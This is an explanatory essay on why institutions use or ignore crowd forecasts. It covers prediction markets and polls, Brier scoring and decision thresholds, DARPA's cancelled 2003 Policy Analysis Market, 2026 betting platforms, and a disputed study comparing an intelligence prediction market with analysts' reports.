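# Why institutions act on or ignore crowd forecasts, and what this suggests about warnings of dangerous AI

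## What a crowd forecast is and when it should change a decision

A crowd forecast is a single probability that combines the judgments of many people. Intelligence agencies, health departments and companies have paid for such forecasts, which have often been more accurate than their own experts' predictions. More recently, forecasters have estimated the probability of dangerous developments in artificial intelligence (AI), hoping that governments and AI companies will prepare for them. But making a good forecast has not been enough to get institutions to act on it.

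The US intelligence community largely solved the first problem, then met the second. In 2010 it opened a forecasting market on its classified network, where staff could bet points on world events. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts there, and that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 of the reviewed reports that agencies send to policymakers ever cited the market. This is one person's estimate, and citations would be far fewer than forecasts anyway because each question draws many forecasts, but it is still a very small number for a platform that ran for ten years.

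Whether this neglect was a mistake depends on how such forecasts work, how good they are, and whether any decision hung on them.

### Markets and polls

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, people usually read that as a 60% chance of a test. A trader who thinks the true chance is 75% expects to gain 15 cents per contract at that price, so she buys and pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks it is 40% sells and pushes it down. The price settles when neither side sees enough profit to continue, and by then it reflects some of what each trader knows.

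The price only approximates a probability. The textbook chapter *Prediction markets* cites the economist Charles Manski's warning that the price also depends on how much money the traders on each side have and how much risk they will bear. The chapter adds that the markets' track record makes this a minor worry in most cases. A more practical problem is that a trader may find nobody to trade with on an obscure question, so some platforms use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price.

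In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and a formula combines them. The simplest formula is the average. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* describes a more elaborate one from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. This formula gave more weight to people who had good records or updated their forecasts often, then moved the combined probability further from 50%. That adjustment makes sense because each person has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If people with different evidence all lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them had alone. The project also identified the top 2% of its participants as "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting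 tournaments.

The best comparison of markets and polls is a randomised experiment, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and followed 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. Team polls beat the market once their forecasts were weighted and adjusted, and their lead was largest early in long-running questions. Much of the polls' success therefore came from the way the forecasts were combined. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, also found that adding people's stated probabilities to market prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone, so the prices had left out some useful information.

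### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Both methods rely on people's mistakes partly cancelling. Francis Galton's classic demonstration used guesses of an ox's weight at a farmers' fair. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* counts 784 people, whose middle guess was better than the individual guesses. If guesses are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the high and low errors mostly cancel in the average.

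The arithmetic shows where this stops. Let k people each make an error with variance σ² (the typical squared size of the error), and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The variance of the error in the average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ at 0 this is σ²/k, so a hundred people cut the squared error to a hundredth. With ρ above 0, the second term in the bracket shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. At ρ = 0.3 a crowd of a million does no better than three or four independent people. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to twelve evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9. The twelve reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random noise averages out, so the panel's verdict is steadier than one member's but almost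 as biased.

Errors become correlated when people draw on the same information. Averaging the estimates of forty analysts who have all read the same mistaken cable is little better than asking one of them. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) offers a correction for crowds with no track record. Each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's. The corrected forecast is three times the average estimate minus twice the average guess. If people say 30% on average but expect the others to say 35%, the correction gives 20%. The formula moves the forecast further from the average guess because the gap between the two answers hints at what people know privately.

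Talking can also correlate people's errors. When a crowd already leans the wrong way, people who see each other's estimates move towards the common answer, and *Improving Collective Estimations* warns that the resulting agreement can be far from the truth. But the best polls in the randomised experiment came from people working together in teams. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the research on this as conflicting. The effect probably depends a good deal on whether people exchange evidence or only numbers.

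There is also a dispute about whether cancellation explains crowd accuracy at all. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that it cannot be the general explanation, and cites three contests. The crowd's average missed the number of candies in a jar by 16.5%, the length of a paper strip by 1.8% and the number of pages in a book by 28.4%, while the winning individuals missed by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%. The winners are a harsh benchmark, since nobody could have named them beforehand, and an institution has to compare the crowd with whomever it would otherwise have asked. Still, the 28.4% error shows that a crowd's average can be far off.

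### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. If an event given a 20% chance happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in five that such an event happens. Two measures help judge a forecaster over many forecasts.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and found that after forecasts of 80% or more, rain fell only half the time, so the forecasters needed to adjust how they assigned probabilities. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

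The Brier score also rewards telling one day from another. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it ran from 0 to 2.) Here two invented forecasters give the chance of ice on a road on three nights:

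| Night | Ice? | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Wednesday | No | 40% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Brier score | | | 0.10 | | 0.22 |

B came closer on two nights out of three but still scored much worse, because squaring the errors gives extra weight to B's confident mistake on Wednesday. Squaring also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21, while claiming certainty would give a worse expected score of 0.30. Brier wanted a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs.

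### Four steps from forecast to action

A score measures how well forecasts matched events. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) calls this match "quality" and distinguishes it from "value", the benefit decision-makers get from the forecast. Four steps lead from quality to value, and only the last two count as use: someone produces a forecast, someone with power sees it, official work cites it, and it changes a decision.

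Research in general also drops out at each step between being produced and influencing a decision. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) surveyed 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities about what had become of their recent work. Of these, 868 had at least sometimes sent results to the practitioners concerned, 800 thought that practitioners had read and understood them, 630 reported citations, and 460 believed that their results had influenced a decision. The largest drop was at the first step, since 361 had not sent their results to anyone who might use them. The later figures are less reliable, because professors are poorly placed to know why an official made a particular choice.

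Each step requires different evidence. A platform's logs show that people made forecasts. Distribution lists, briefing records or testimony can show that an official saw one, and the text of a report shows whether it cited one. It is much harder to show that a forecast changed a decision, because that requires evidence of what the official would otherwise have done, such as an earlier draft of the plan or a standing rule that triggers action at a set probability. Evidence of one step also doesn't prove the next. Officials sometimes cite research to justify a view they already hold, which Landry and colleagues call symbolic use. An official might also read a forecast, quietly order a precaution and cite nothing. A count of citations, like the estimate of 10 to 20 reports, can therefore overstate or understate influence.

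### The decision threshold

Suppose an official can pay a cost C for a precaution that prevents a loss L. With the precaution, the bill is C whatever happens. Without it, the bill is L if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so with probability p the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth buying when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

That ratio is the decision threshold. With C = 10 and L = 200, it is 5%.

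| Probability | Expected loss without precaution | Cost of precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 8% | 16 | 10 | Act |
| 20% | 40 | 10 | Act |
| 40% | 80 | 10 | Act |

If the right choice changes when the probability passes 5%, a revision from 2% to 8% changes it despite looking minor, while a revision from 20% to 40% does not, even though it doubles the expected loss. An interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That is correct for a decision with a 5% threshold, but the same revision would change the right choice if the threshold were 30%.

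The probability that justifies acting is often low. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft. Such decisions depend on differences between small probabilities, which a word like "unlikely" does not convey.

The threshold also explains how a more accurate forecaster can be less useful. A gritting crew with a threshold of 12.5% would have gone out on all three nights if it had used A's forecasts. With B's, it would have stayed in on Tuesday and saved a trip, even though B has the worse Brier score. Three nights are far too few to choose between the forecasters, but the point applies generally. Richardson notes that a skill score built on the Brier score equals the overall benefit to users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. No single institution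 has such a spread of thresholds, so a forecaster's score may improve without changing any of a particular institution's decisions.

Richardson notes that the rule assumes the user can put the consequences into numbers and cares only about the long-run average. Neither assumption fits a decision about war well. The simple version also assumes that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only half the expected loss, the threshold doubles, to 10% in the example. The official's threshold may also differ from the public's, for instance if the official would be blamed for a false alarm.

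So ignoring an accurate forecast is sometimes reasonable. The official's own estimate may already have been on the right side of the threshold, or there may have been no precaution available. The forecast may have come too late. Stewart, Pielke and Nath, who studied snow removal, list timely delivery among the conditions for a better forecast to do any good. Or the forecast may have answered the wrong question. Paal describes what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Tournaments need concrete questions whose answers can be checked, while many important decisions rest on broader considerations. For example, the probability of a missile test is of limited help to an official deciding whether to impose sanctions. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of a test if the sanctions go ahead, would help more, especially alongside the probability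 if they don't.

To show that an official was wrong to ignore a forecast, a critic must show that the decision was still open, that a practical precaution was available, and that the forecast and the official's own estimate fell on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. The forecasters' record at the time must also have justified trusting them over the official's other sources. The fact that the event later happened does not settle the question. An official with a 5% threshold should act on an 8% forecast, even though the precaution will be unnecessary 92 times in 100. A stronger test is to add up the losses from both precautions and events over many decisions, and see whether following the forecasts would have reduced the total.

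### Four explanations for neglect

When ignoring a forecast does look like a mistake, one explanation is that analysts and managers avoid scored probabilities because these leave a record of their errors. Or classification or commercial confidentiality may keep the numbers from people who could act on them. Analysts may also resist because a crowd that outperforms specialists lowers the specialists' standing, and quoting it doesn't help their careers. Even people who receive the forecast and could act on it may ignore it if they see only a percentage, without reasons or any link to a choice they face. These causes can operate together, but institutions have changed them separately. For example, moving a platform off a classified network removes much of the secrecy but doesn't change analysts' incentives.

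## The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market, cancelled in 2003

The Policy Analysis Market, the best-known government plan for a prediction market, would have let members of the public bet on the stability of the Middle East. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, cancelled it in July 2003, before it opened and a day after two senators denounced it. People objected to the idea of betting on such events at all. Because the market never produced a forecast, its accuracy played no part in the cancellation, and officials never had the chance to use or ignore it.

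### What DARPA planned

The economist Robin Hanson tells the project's history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. DARPA began funding research on prediction markets in 2001, under a programme it later named FutureMAP (Futures Markets Applied to Prediction). Net Exchange, one of the firms it funded, designed the Policy Analysis Market in San Diego with Hanson and other academics. They wanted to cover instability around the world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, charged so much to judge what had happened in each country that they limited the market to eight countries in the Middle East.

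Most of the contracts were rather dry. *The Policy Analysis Market*, by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, lists five for each country: economic health, civil stability, military disposition, and economic and military involvement with the United States. Five global contracts covered US share prices, US economic output, world trade, US military deaths and deaths from terrorism. Traders could also propose yes-or-no questions about specific near-term events for the operators to approve or reject.

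Anyone could have registered by choosing a username and depositing money, and the designers planned for 10,000 traders. The rules barred government agencies from trading. Only a bank would have known the traders' identities, because the designers thought that many of the people they most wanted would insist on anonymity. The project had only $50,000 to subsidise its automated market maker, so bets would have been tiny. Hanson recalls a limit of a few tens of dollars per bet, but he gave a ceiling of $100 in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003). By his account, trading would have started in September with a hundred testers, each given $100 by the project, and opened to the public in January 2004.

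FutureMAP was also meant to include closed markets for intelligence analysts. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) describes groups of perhaps twenty or thirty people who could draw on classified information and would gain nothing by pleasing their bosses. US intelligence agencies later opened such a market. Hanson's team settled on a public one because moving money between agencies was legally difficult and no single agency was strongly interested in collaborating. The market therefore had no obvious customer inside government even before the senators heard of it.

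### How combined contracts give a conditional forecast

The designers mainly wanted to let people bet on combinations of events, because the prices would then show how traders expected one event to affect another. Hanson gave Nextgov the example of whether withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would raise or lower the number of Americans killed by terrorists.

A simpler version, with invented prices, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a contract paying a dollar if the troops leave trades at 40 cents. Another contract pays a dollar only if the troops leave and Saudi Arabia then has serious unrest, and it trades at 12 cents. The chance of unrest if the troops leave is

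0.12 / 0.40 = 30%

If "the troops stay" trades at 60 cents and "the troops stay and there is unrest" trades at 9 cents, the chance of unrest if they stay is 0.09 / 0.60, or 15%. The difference between this and the chance of unrest if they leave is not necessarily the effect of withdrawing. Washington might pull troops out because unrest was already building, and traders would allow for that in their prices.

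The number of combinations also grows quickly, and few people will want to trade any particular one. In an early trial, a dozen students trading combinations for real money made only about a dozen trades in a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then built an automated market maker for combinations. In laboratory tests, six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, enough to determine the probability of every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The market maker was also more accurate than the two alternatives.

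Conditional contracts would have helped with another problem, which DARPA itself raised. If the Pentagon saw a high price on a coup in Jordan and prevented the coup, traders who had correctly seen it coming would lose their money, and informed people would stop trading. Surowiecki suggests making such bets conditional on what the United States does. A bet on a coup "if the US does not intervene" could return everyone's stake if the US intervenes.

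### Two days in July

The project was politically vulnerable even before its sample contracts drew attention. It belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, which also ran Total Information Awareness, a surveillance project so unpopular that the Senate had already voted to cut off funding for the whole office. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, headed the office. He had been convicted of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, though the conviction was later overturned. In May 2003 DARPA described FutureMAP to Congress using the example of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Then Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, put a sample trading screen faintly in the background of the market's website. To add interest, he included contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack.

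On Monday 28 July, days before registration was due to open, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan reads out the sample contracts, which also included the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden called the scheme "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". He said DARPA had spent $600,000 on the market and that the administration wanted another $8 million for FutureMAP over two years. Both senators said they didn't know all the details, and Wyden said they were relying on the website alone.

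DARPA at first defended the research in a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003). It said that markets were good at gathering scattered and even hidden information and often beat expert opinion. But it admitted that it was very uncertain whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to stop attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. Hanson later wrote that DARPA said nothing that day. That is wrong as written, although DARPA's statement did not correct the claim that people would be betting on individual attacks.

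By Tuesday the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*. The Senate's Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, showed the sample screen on the Senate floor and demanded a public apology to the families of September 11 victims, according to the record of the debate, *Trading in Death* (2003). The sample contracts had already disappeared from the website. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, called DARPA's director, Tony Tether, and announced that they had "mutually agreed that this thing should be stopped", according to CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003). At another hearing, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said he had learned of the programme from the newspaper on his way there. He told senators, "I share your shock at this kind of program", according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon Abandons Terrorism Betting Plan*.

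The agency's press release on Tuesday, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), cited as grounds for ending the research the same two uncertainties that DARPA had listed on Monday as questions for it to answer. Nobody had learned anything new about either uncertainty overnight. Two days later, a defence official told reporters that Poindexter had decided to resign, according to AFP's *Poindexter to resign* (2003).

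Hanson maintains that the senators' central charge was false because the team never meant to offer bets on individual terrorist attacks. He also complains that nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the offending parts could be dropped. He has a point about how quickly the market was cancelled. But the design did allow contracts on particular events. The designers had spent two years on conditional forecasts of civil stability, yet they illustrated the market with lurid examples. The website advertised an assassination, and DARPA's own report to Congress used a biological attack. Someone who had read only DARPA's publicity could reasonably have believed the senators.

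### The objections and the replies

Much of the opposition was moral disgust. Hillary Clinton called the scheme a futures market on death. Surowiecki replies that government analysts ask every day whether the Jordanian monarchy will fall, and he finds it hard to see why outsiders answering the same question would be immoral. He adds that life insurers bet on when people will die. This is a good answer to the charge that such forecasts are inherently wrong, but it doesn't address Dorgan's more practical complaint. He asked how the king of Jordan, an American ally, would feel about a Pentagon-sponsored market in his overthrow. An analyst's estimate of the chance of a coup stays in a classified file, while the market's price would have been on the internet. The operators could have solved this problem by refusing such contracts, without much effect on the rest of the market.

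The senators also feared that people would profit from violence. Some worried that terrorists would bet on attacks they were already planning. Hanson replied that they would be selling information: "we're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones*, 2003). Daschle worried that traders would arrange the events they had bet on. The stake limit addresses this fairly well. At 23 cents, one of the sample prices he showed, a $100 bet would have made a profit of about $335, and less in practice because buying pushes the price up. That is too little to motivate an assassination, but it is probably also too little to bribe a terrorist into revealing an attack, so this reply undercuts Hanson's.

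Wyden thought that terrorists might instead bet to mislead the authorities. Net Exchange had run laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start. A false price also gives better-informed traders a chance to make money by correcting it, but this defence is weaker when few people are trading, as the designers expected here. Even if a market resists manipulation, decision-makers may disregard its prices. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which people playing managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none.

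The risk of leaks drew less attention in 2003. A market that attracts people with secret knowledge also reveals some of that knowledge through its prices, which an enemy can read as easily as the Pentagon can. The designers' main protection was the rule against trading by government agencies. But they had also promised that the government would never learn who the traders were, which would have made it hard to catch an official trading from home. Another idea was to hide some prices from the public. According to Bayesian Investor Blog (2005), this is harder than it sounds because the exchange would also have to delay telling traders about the affected trades.

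### Betting on war in 2026

Private companies now run the kind of market that the Pentagon cancelled. People trade billions of dollars a month on the two biggest public platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi. Most of this trading is on sport, but people can also bet on questions such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday. Contracts on conflicts and similar risks typically attract about $82,000 in trades each, more than the Policy Analysis Market's entire subsidy.

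Some traders appear to have known about military operations in advance. In January 2026 an anonymous Polymarket account won roughly $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before US forces seized him. In February Israeli authorities announced charges against an army reservist and a civilian, accusing them of using classified information to bet on military operations. The Israeli case is stronger evidence of inside knowledge, because the timing of the Maduro bet could have been luck. It is even harder to tell whether a market price reflects inside knowledge. In June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed the possibility of a US strike on Iran, prediction market prices implied a 58% chance of one that week, and it later emerged that B-2 bombers were already on their way. The price may have reflected leaked plans, or traders may just have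 taken the US president's threats more seriously than the experts did.

These cases support part of Hanson's reply, since they show that money can get people to reveal secrets. But he was imagining terrorists who would reveal their plans to the United States, while the Israeli charges concern people on a government's own side whose bets could have warned the target. The stakes are also no longer small, as they were in the 2003 design, which made it fairly safe. A six-figure win is a temptation to a soldier. The cases make leaks a much stronger objection than they seemed in 2003, and profiting from violence a somewhat stronger one. They don't show that betting causes violence, because the traders in both cases were betting on operations that governments had planned for their own reasons.

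Larger stakes might be worth the risk if they made forecasts much better. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs an AI forecasting company, tested this in a study for the magazine Asterisk (2026). Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets, which made up about three quarters of his sample.

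### Who reads the public markets

Schwarz mainly asked whether all this betting produces information that anybody needs. He took about 194,000 markets that ran on Kalshi and Polymarket between January 2024 and March 2026, and removed categories he judged never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, which left 13,500. He then used his company's AI tools to sort these by five possible benefits to a reader, adjusting the criteria until the results satisfied him. This left 6,797 potentially useful markets, or 3.5% of the original set.

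| Possible benefit | Markets | Money traded | What Schwarz found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Real demand, mostly through news reports |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% of the money was on US interest rates, which others already forecast |
| Anticipating policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Tariff markets were useful, but a few famous questions took most of the money |
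| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two thirds of the money was on the Epstein files |
| Producing new information | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI | Questions too poor to guide a decision |

In the three middle categories, he found that heavily traded markets were accurate, but he saw no evidence that anyone was paying attention to them, or should be. For example, a central banker has no reason to look at an accurate market that repeats what interest-rate futures already show.

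The 3.5% depends heavily on Schwarz's judgment. He leaves out election markets, for example, because he thinks polls already give good odds and few people would act on a small difference in the odds. He also told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that he began the study expecting to find little public benefit. His evidence about readers comes largely from visible uses, such as newspaper citations, and a shipping company that rerouted a vessel because of a Polymarket price would have little reason to announce it. His figures are good evidence that most of the betting serves the bettors, but weaker evidence that institutions never use the rest.

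DARPA had originally hoped that markets would give early warning of surprises, but Schwarz found that these markets can track a known crisis and rarely reveal a new one. He had planned a category for early warning but dropped it after his editors objected. A public market needs many traders before its price means much, and a threat attracts many traders only once it is in the news. The suspected insider trades are a partial exception, but a warning is hard to act on when it arrives hours before an attack and gives no indication of whether the trader knows anything.

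When Kalshi launched in 2021, it offered the kind of question that experts had asked for, with weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations. These markets averaged only $8,000 in trades, and some were badly wrong. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant pushed them past it. Given that record, hospital systems and public health agencies had little reason to adopt the forecasts, and Schwarz found no sign that any ever did.

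Poor accuracy can't explain why institutions have made so little use of Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs prediction polls rather than a market. Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, writes that it has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years, "with minimal institutional impact". It has even tried conditional questions like those Hanson's team wanted to offer the Pentagon, and institutions haven't taken those up either. Schwarz is giving a summary rather than a count of decisions, but as a former insider he had every reason to notice successes. He does report a small one from February 2020, when he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. He got the forecast while he could still change his plans, and doing so was only a minor sacrifice.

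## Were the US intelligence community's crowd forecasts more accurate than its reports?

Seven years after the Pentagon cancelled its public market, US intelligence agencies opened one that only their own staff could use. Staff traded for points, so nobody could profit from an attack, and allies could not go online and see prices on events such as coups. The agencies then made little use of the prices. The evidence that the market's forecasts were better than the official ones is thinner than people often suggest, partly because nobody could simply look up how accurate the reports had been. The agencies did not systematically check their own estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

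### The classified market and the public tournament

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010. Its traders bought and sold shares in the answers to narrow questions, such as whether two armed groups would clash before a given date. A clash might be defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. An automated market maker quoted the prices, and administrators settled each question, mostly from news reports. The market had thousands of participants, but only several hundred traded regularly.

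In the same year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, launched Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme to find better ways to collect and combine forecasts. IARPA picked five university and industry teams to compete, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) count four tournaments between 2011 and 2015 and more than a million forecasts.

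Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers from outside the agencies. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of these volunteers over two years and found them above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The project trained some of its forecasters to look for comparable past cases, average several opinions and watch for common biases. It also put some in teams, where they could share evidence and argue. Each year it moved its new superforecasters into elite teams. Their scores improved the following year, though they should have fallen if these forecasters had merely been lucky.

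AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams of ordinary forecasters in the project did about 10% better than the plain crowd. Prediction markets did about 20% better than those teams, and superforecaster teams did 15% to 30% better than the markets.

Last, the project used a formula to weight the forecasts and move the combined result away from 50%. The most relevant version, "All Surveys Logit", weighted people by past accuracy, expertise and scores on psychological tests. The researchers tuned how far the formula moved the result. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn a combined forecast of 70% into one of about 84%.

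### Turning a report into a number

ACE compared crowds with one another. The main published test of a crowd against the agencies' reports is Stastny and Lehner's IARPA-funded study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018). The comparison was difficult because reports seldom contain statements that can be scored for accuracy. In an example that Stastny and Lehner invented to resemble real reports, analysts "cannot rule out" that members of one group might seek to confront another group's militia.

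The researchers took 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, covering more than 30 regions. The reports were a strong benchmark for the market because each gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies, who were among the most expert people on its topic. The researchers drew 99 forecasts from the reports and posted each as a question on the market. They defined the terms of 71 questions precisely and left the other 28 in vaguer language, closer to the original.

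Five experienced analysts who did not take part in the market then read the reports, though usually only two or three of them covered any one question. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. the reader's own opinion before reading the report
2. the probability that the report seemed to imply
3. that implied probability, adjusted for events since publication
4. the reader's own opinion afterwards

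The second number stood for the report. The researchers compared it with the market's price on the day the reader submitted it.

The probabilities implied by the reports differed from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market's probabilities. The gap of 0.114 is far too large to be due to chance, and it was similar for precise questions (0.107) and vague ones (0.127). The market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions.

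Neither source was well calibrated. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a 60% to 80% chance, eight happened. The market put 15 events in that range, and four happened. Only 18 of the 99 events happened at all, so a source could have gained an advantage by giving every event a low probability. The market did give lower probabilities overall, but it was also better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. It gave an average of about 61% to events that happened and 29% to those that did not, compared with about 56% and 41% for the reports. These are rough averages calculated from the study's calibration figures, using the middle of each probability band.

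The market also had fresher information. The researchers posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, and traders could keep reacting to news. If news explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for those over 50 days. This isn't decisive, because the questions with long delays may have differed in other ways. The readers' third number, which allowed for later events, is a better check. Allowing for those events cut the reports' average miss only from 0.416 to 0.394, which closes about a fifth of the gap with the market.

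Two or more readers answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. Because the reports' wording was so vague, it's unclear how much the accuracy scores depended on the readers' own judgment rather than on the reports' forecasts.

### Whose opinion did the readers report?

The psychologist David Mandel pressed this point in a commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...* (2019). He started with the order of the questions. Readers wrote down their own probability, and then the researchers asked them to set it aside and work out what probability the report implied. Mandel doubts that people can do this, and notes that judges struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. Readers may fall back on their own recent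 answer because it is difficult to extract one number from a whole report.

He then reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own first opinions and the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Readers who were better forecasters also attributed more accurate probabilities to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. That figure comes from only five people, but their Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy could depend heavily on who read them.

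Mandel's next comparison is the most damaging to the original study. He put the market and all four of the readers' numbers on the same scale, where lower is better:

| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own opinion after reading | 0.150 |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own opinion before reading | 0.194 |
| Report, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Report as the readers understood it | 0.252 |

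The second number was clearly less accurate than the readers' own first guesses. It should have been at least as accurate if it cleanly captured what the government's chosen experts thought, since the readers were less specialised. Mandel infers that the task itself made the forecasts worse, because readers drew on their own views and then corrected for them too much or too little. The readers' first guesses were about as accurate as the market, although each reader had worked alone. Their opinions after reading were more accurate still, but their lead over the market was small enough to be due to chance.

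So even if the market really was more accurate than the reports, pooling opinions may not have been the reason. Mandel lists several other differences. Traders chose their questions and when to answer them, and they later learned whether they were right. They were also volunteers, who probably included a good share of the analysts who like working with numbers and are good at it. An analyst writing a report has an assigned topic, a deadline and managers to satisfy.

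Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, defended the readers with an analogy. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month of the coming year, then copies the forecasts from a weather website. The two lists will be highly correlated because July is warmer than January, even though the guesses did not influence the copying. Likewise, a reader's opinion and the report's forecast should be similar if both contain some truth about the same event.

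To separate this from bias, they correlated each reader's interpretations with other readers' opinions, which could not have influenced them. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the opinion and interpretation came from the same person. The difference between the squares of these figures is about 0.12, so the readers' own views account for roughly 12% of the variation in the numbers they gave the reports.

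They also argued that a vague report has no correct probability for readers to get wrong, since an author who writes "fair chance" may not have had anything more precise in mind. They had measured the reports' accuracy using readers' interpretations, and if readers' own views influenced those interpretations, this would help explain why the reports performed badly.

Lehner and Stastny are right that a correlation of 0.52 is poor evidence of contamination without a baseline. Their baseline is sensible, although some of the reader-to-reader correlations rest on as few as 15 forecasts. Their second argument is also persuasive, because an official who needs a probability has to infer one from the report's text. But officials may interpret a report differently from these five analysts, and they can ask its author what it means.

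The reply does not address Mandel's finding that individual readers did as well as the market. The market and the readers' first opinions were level on the Brier score. The market looks better on the original study's measure, the average miss (0.302 against 0.371), but that measure, unlike the Brier score, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence.

On these questions, a person who wanted a probability would still have done better to look at the market than to infer one from a report. The study doesn't show that the people who wrote the reports were worse forecasters, because nobody asked them for numbers. It also doesn't show that the market's advantage came from combining many people's judgments, since a good analyst writing down a percentage might have done just as well.

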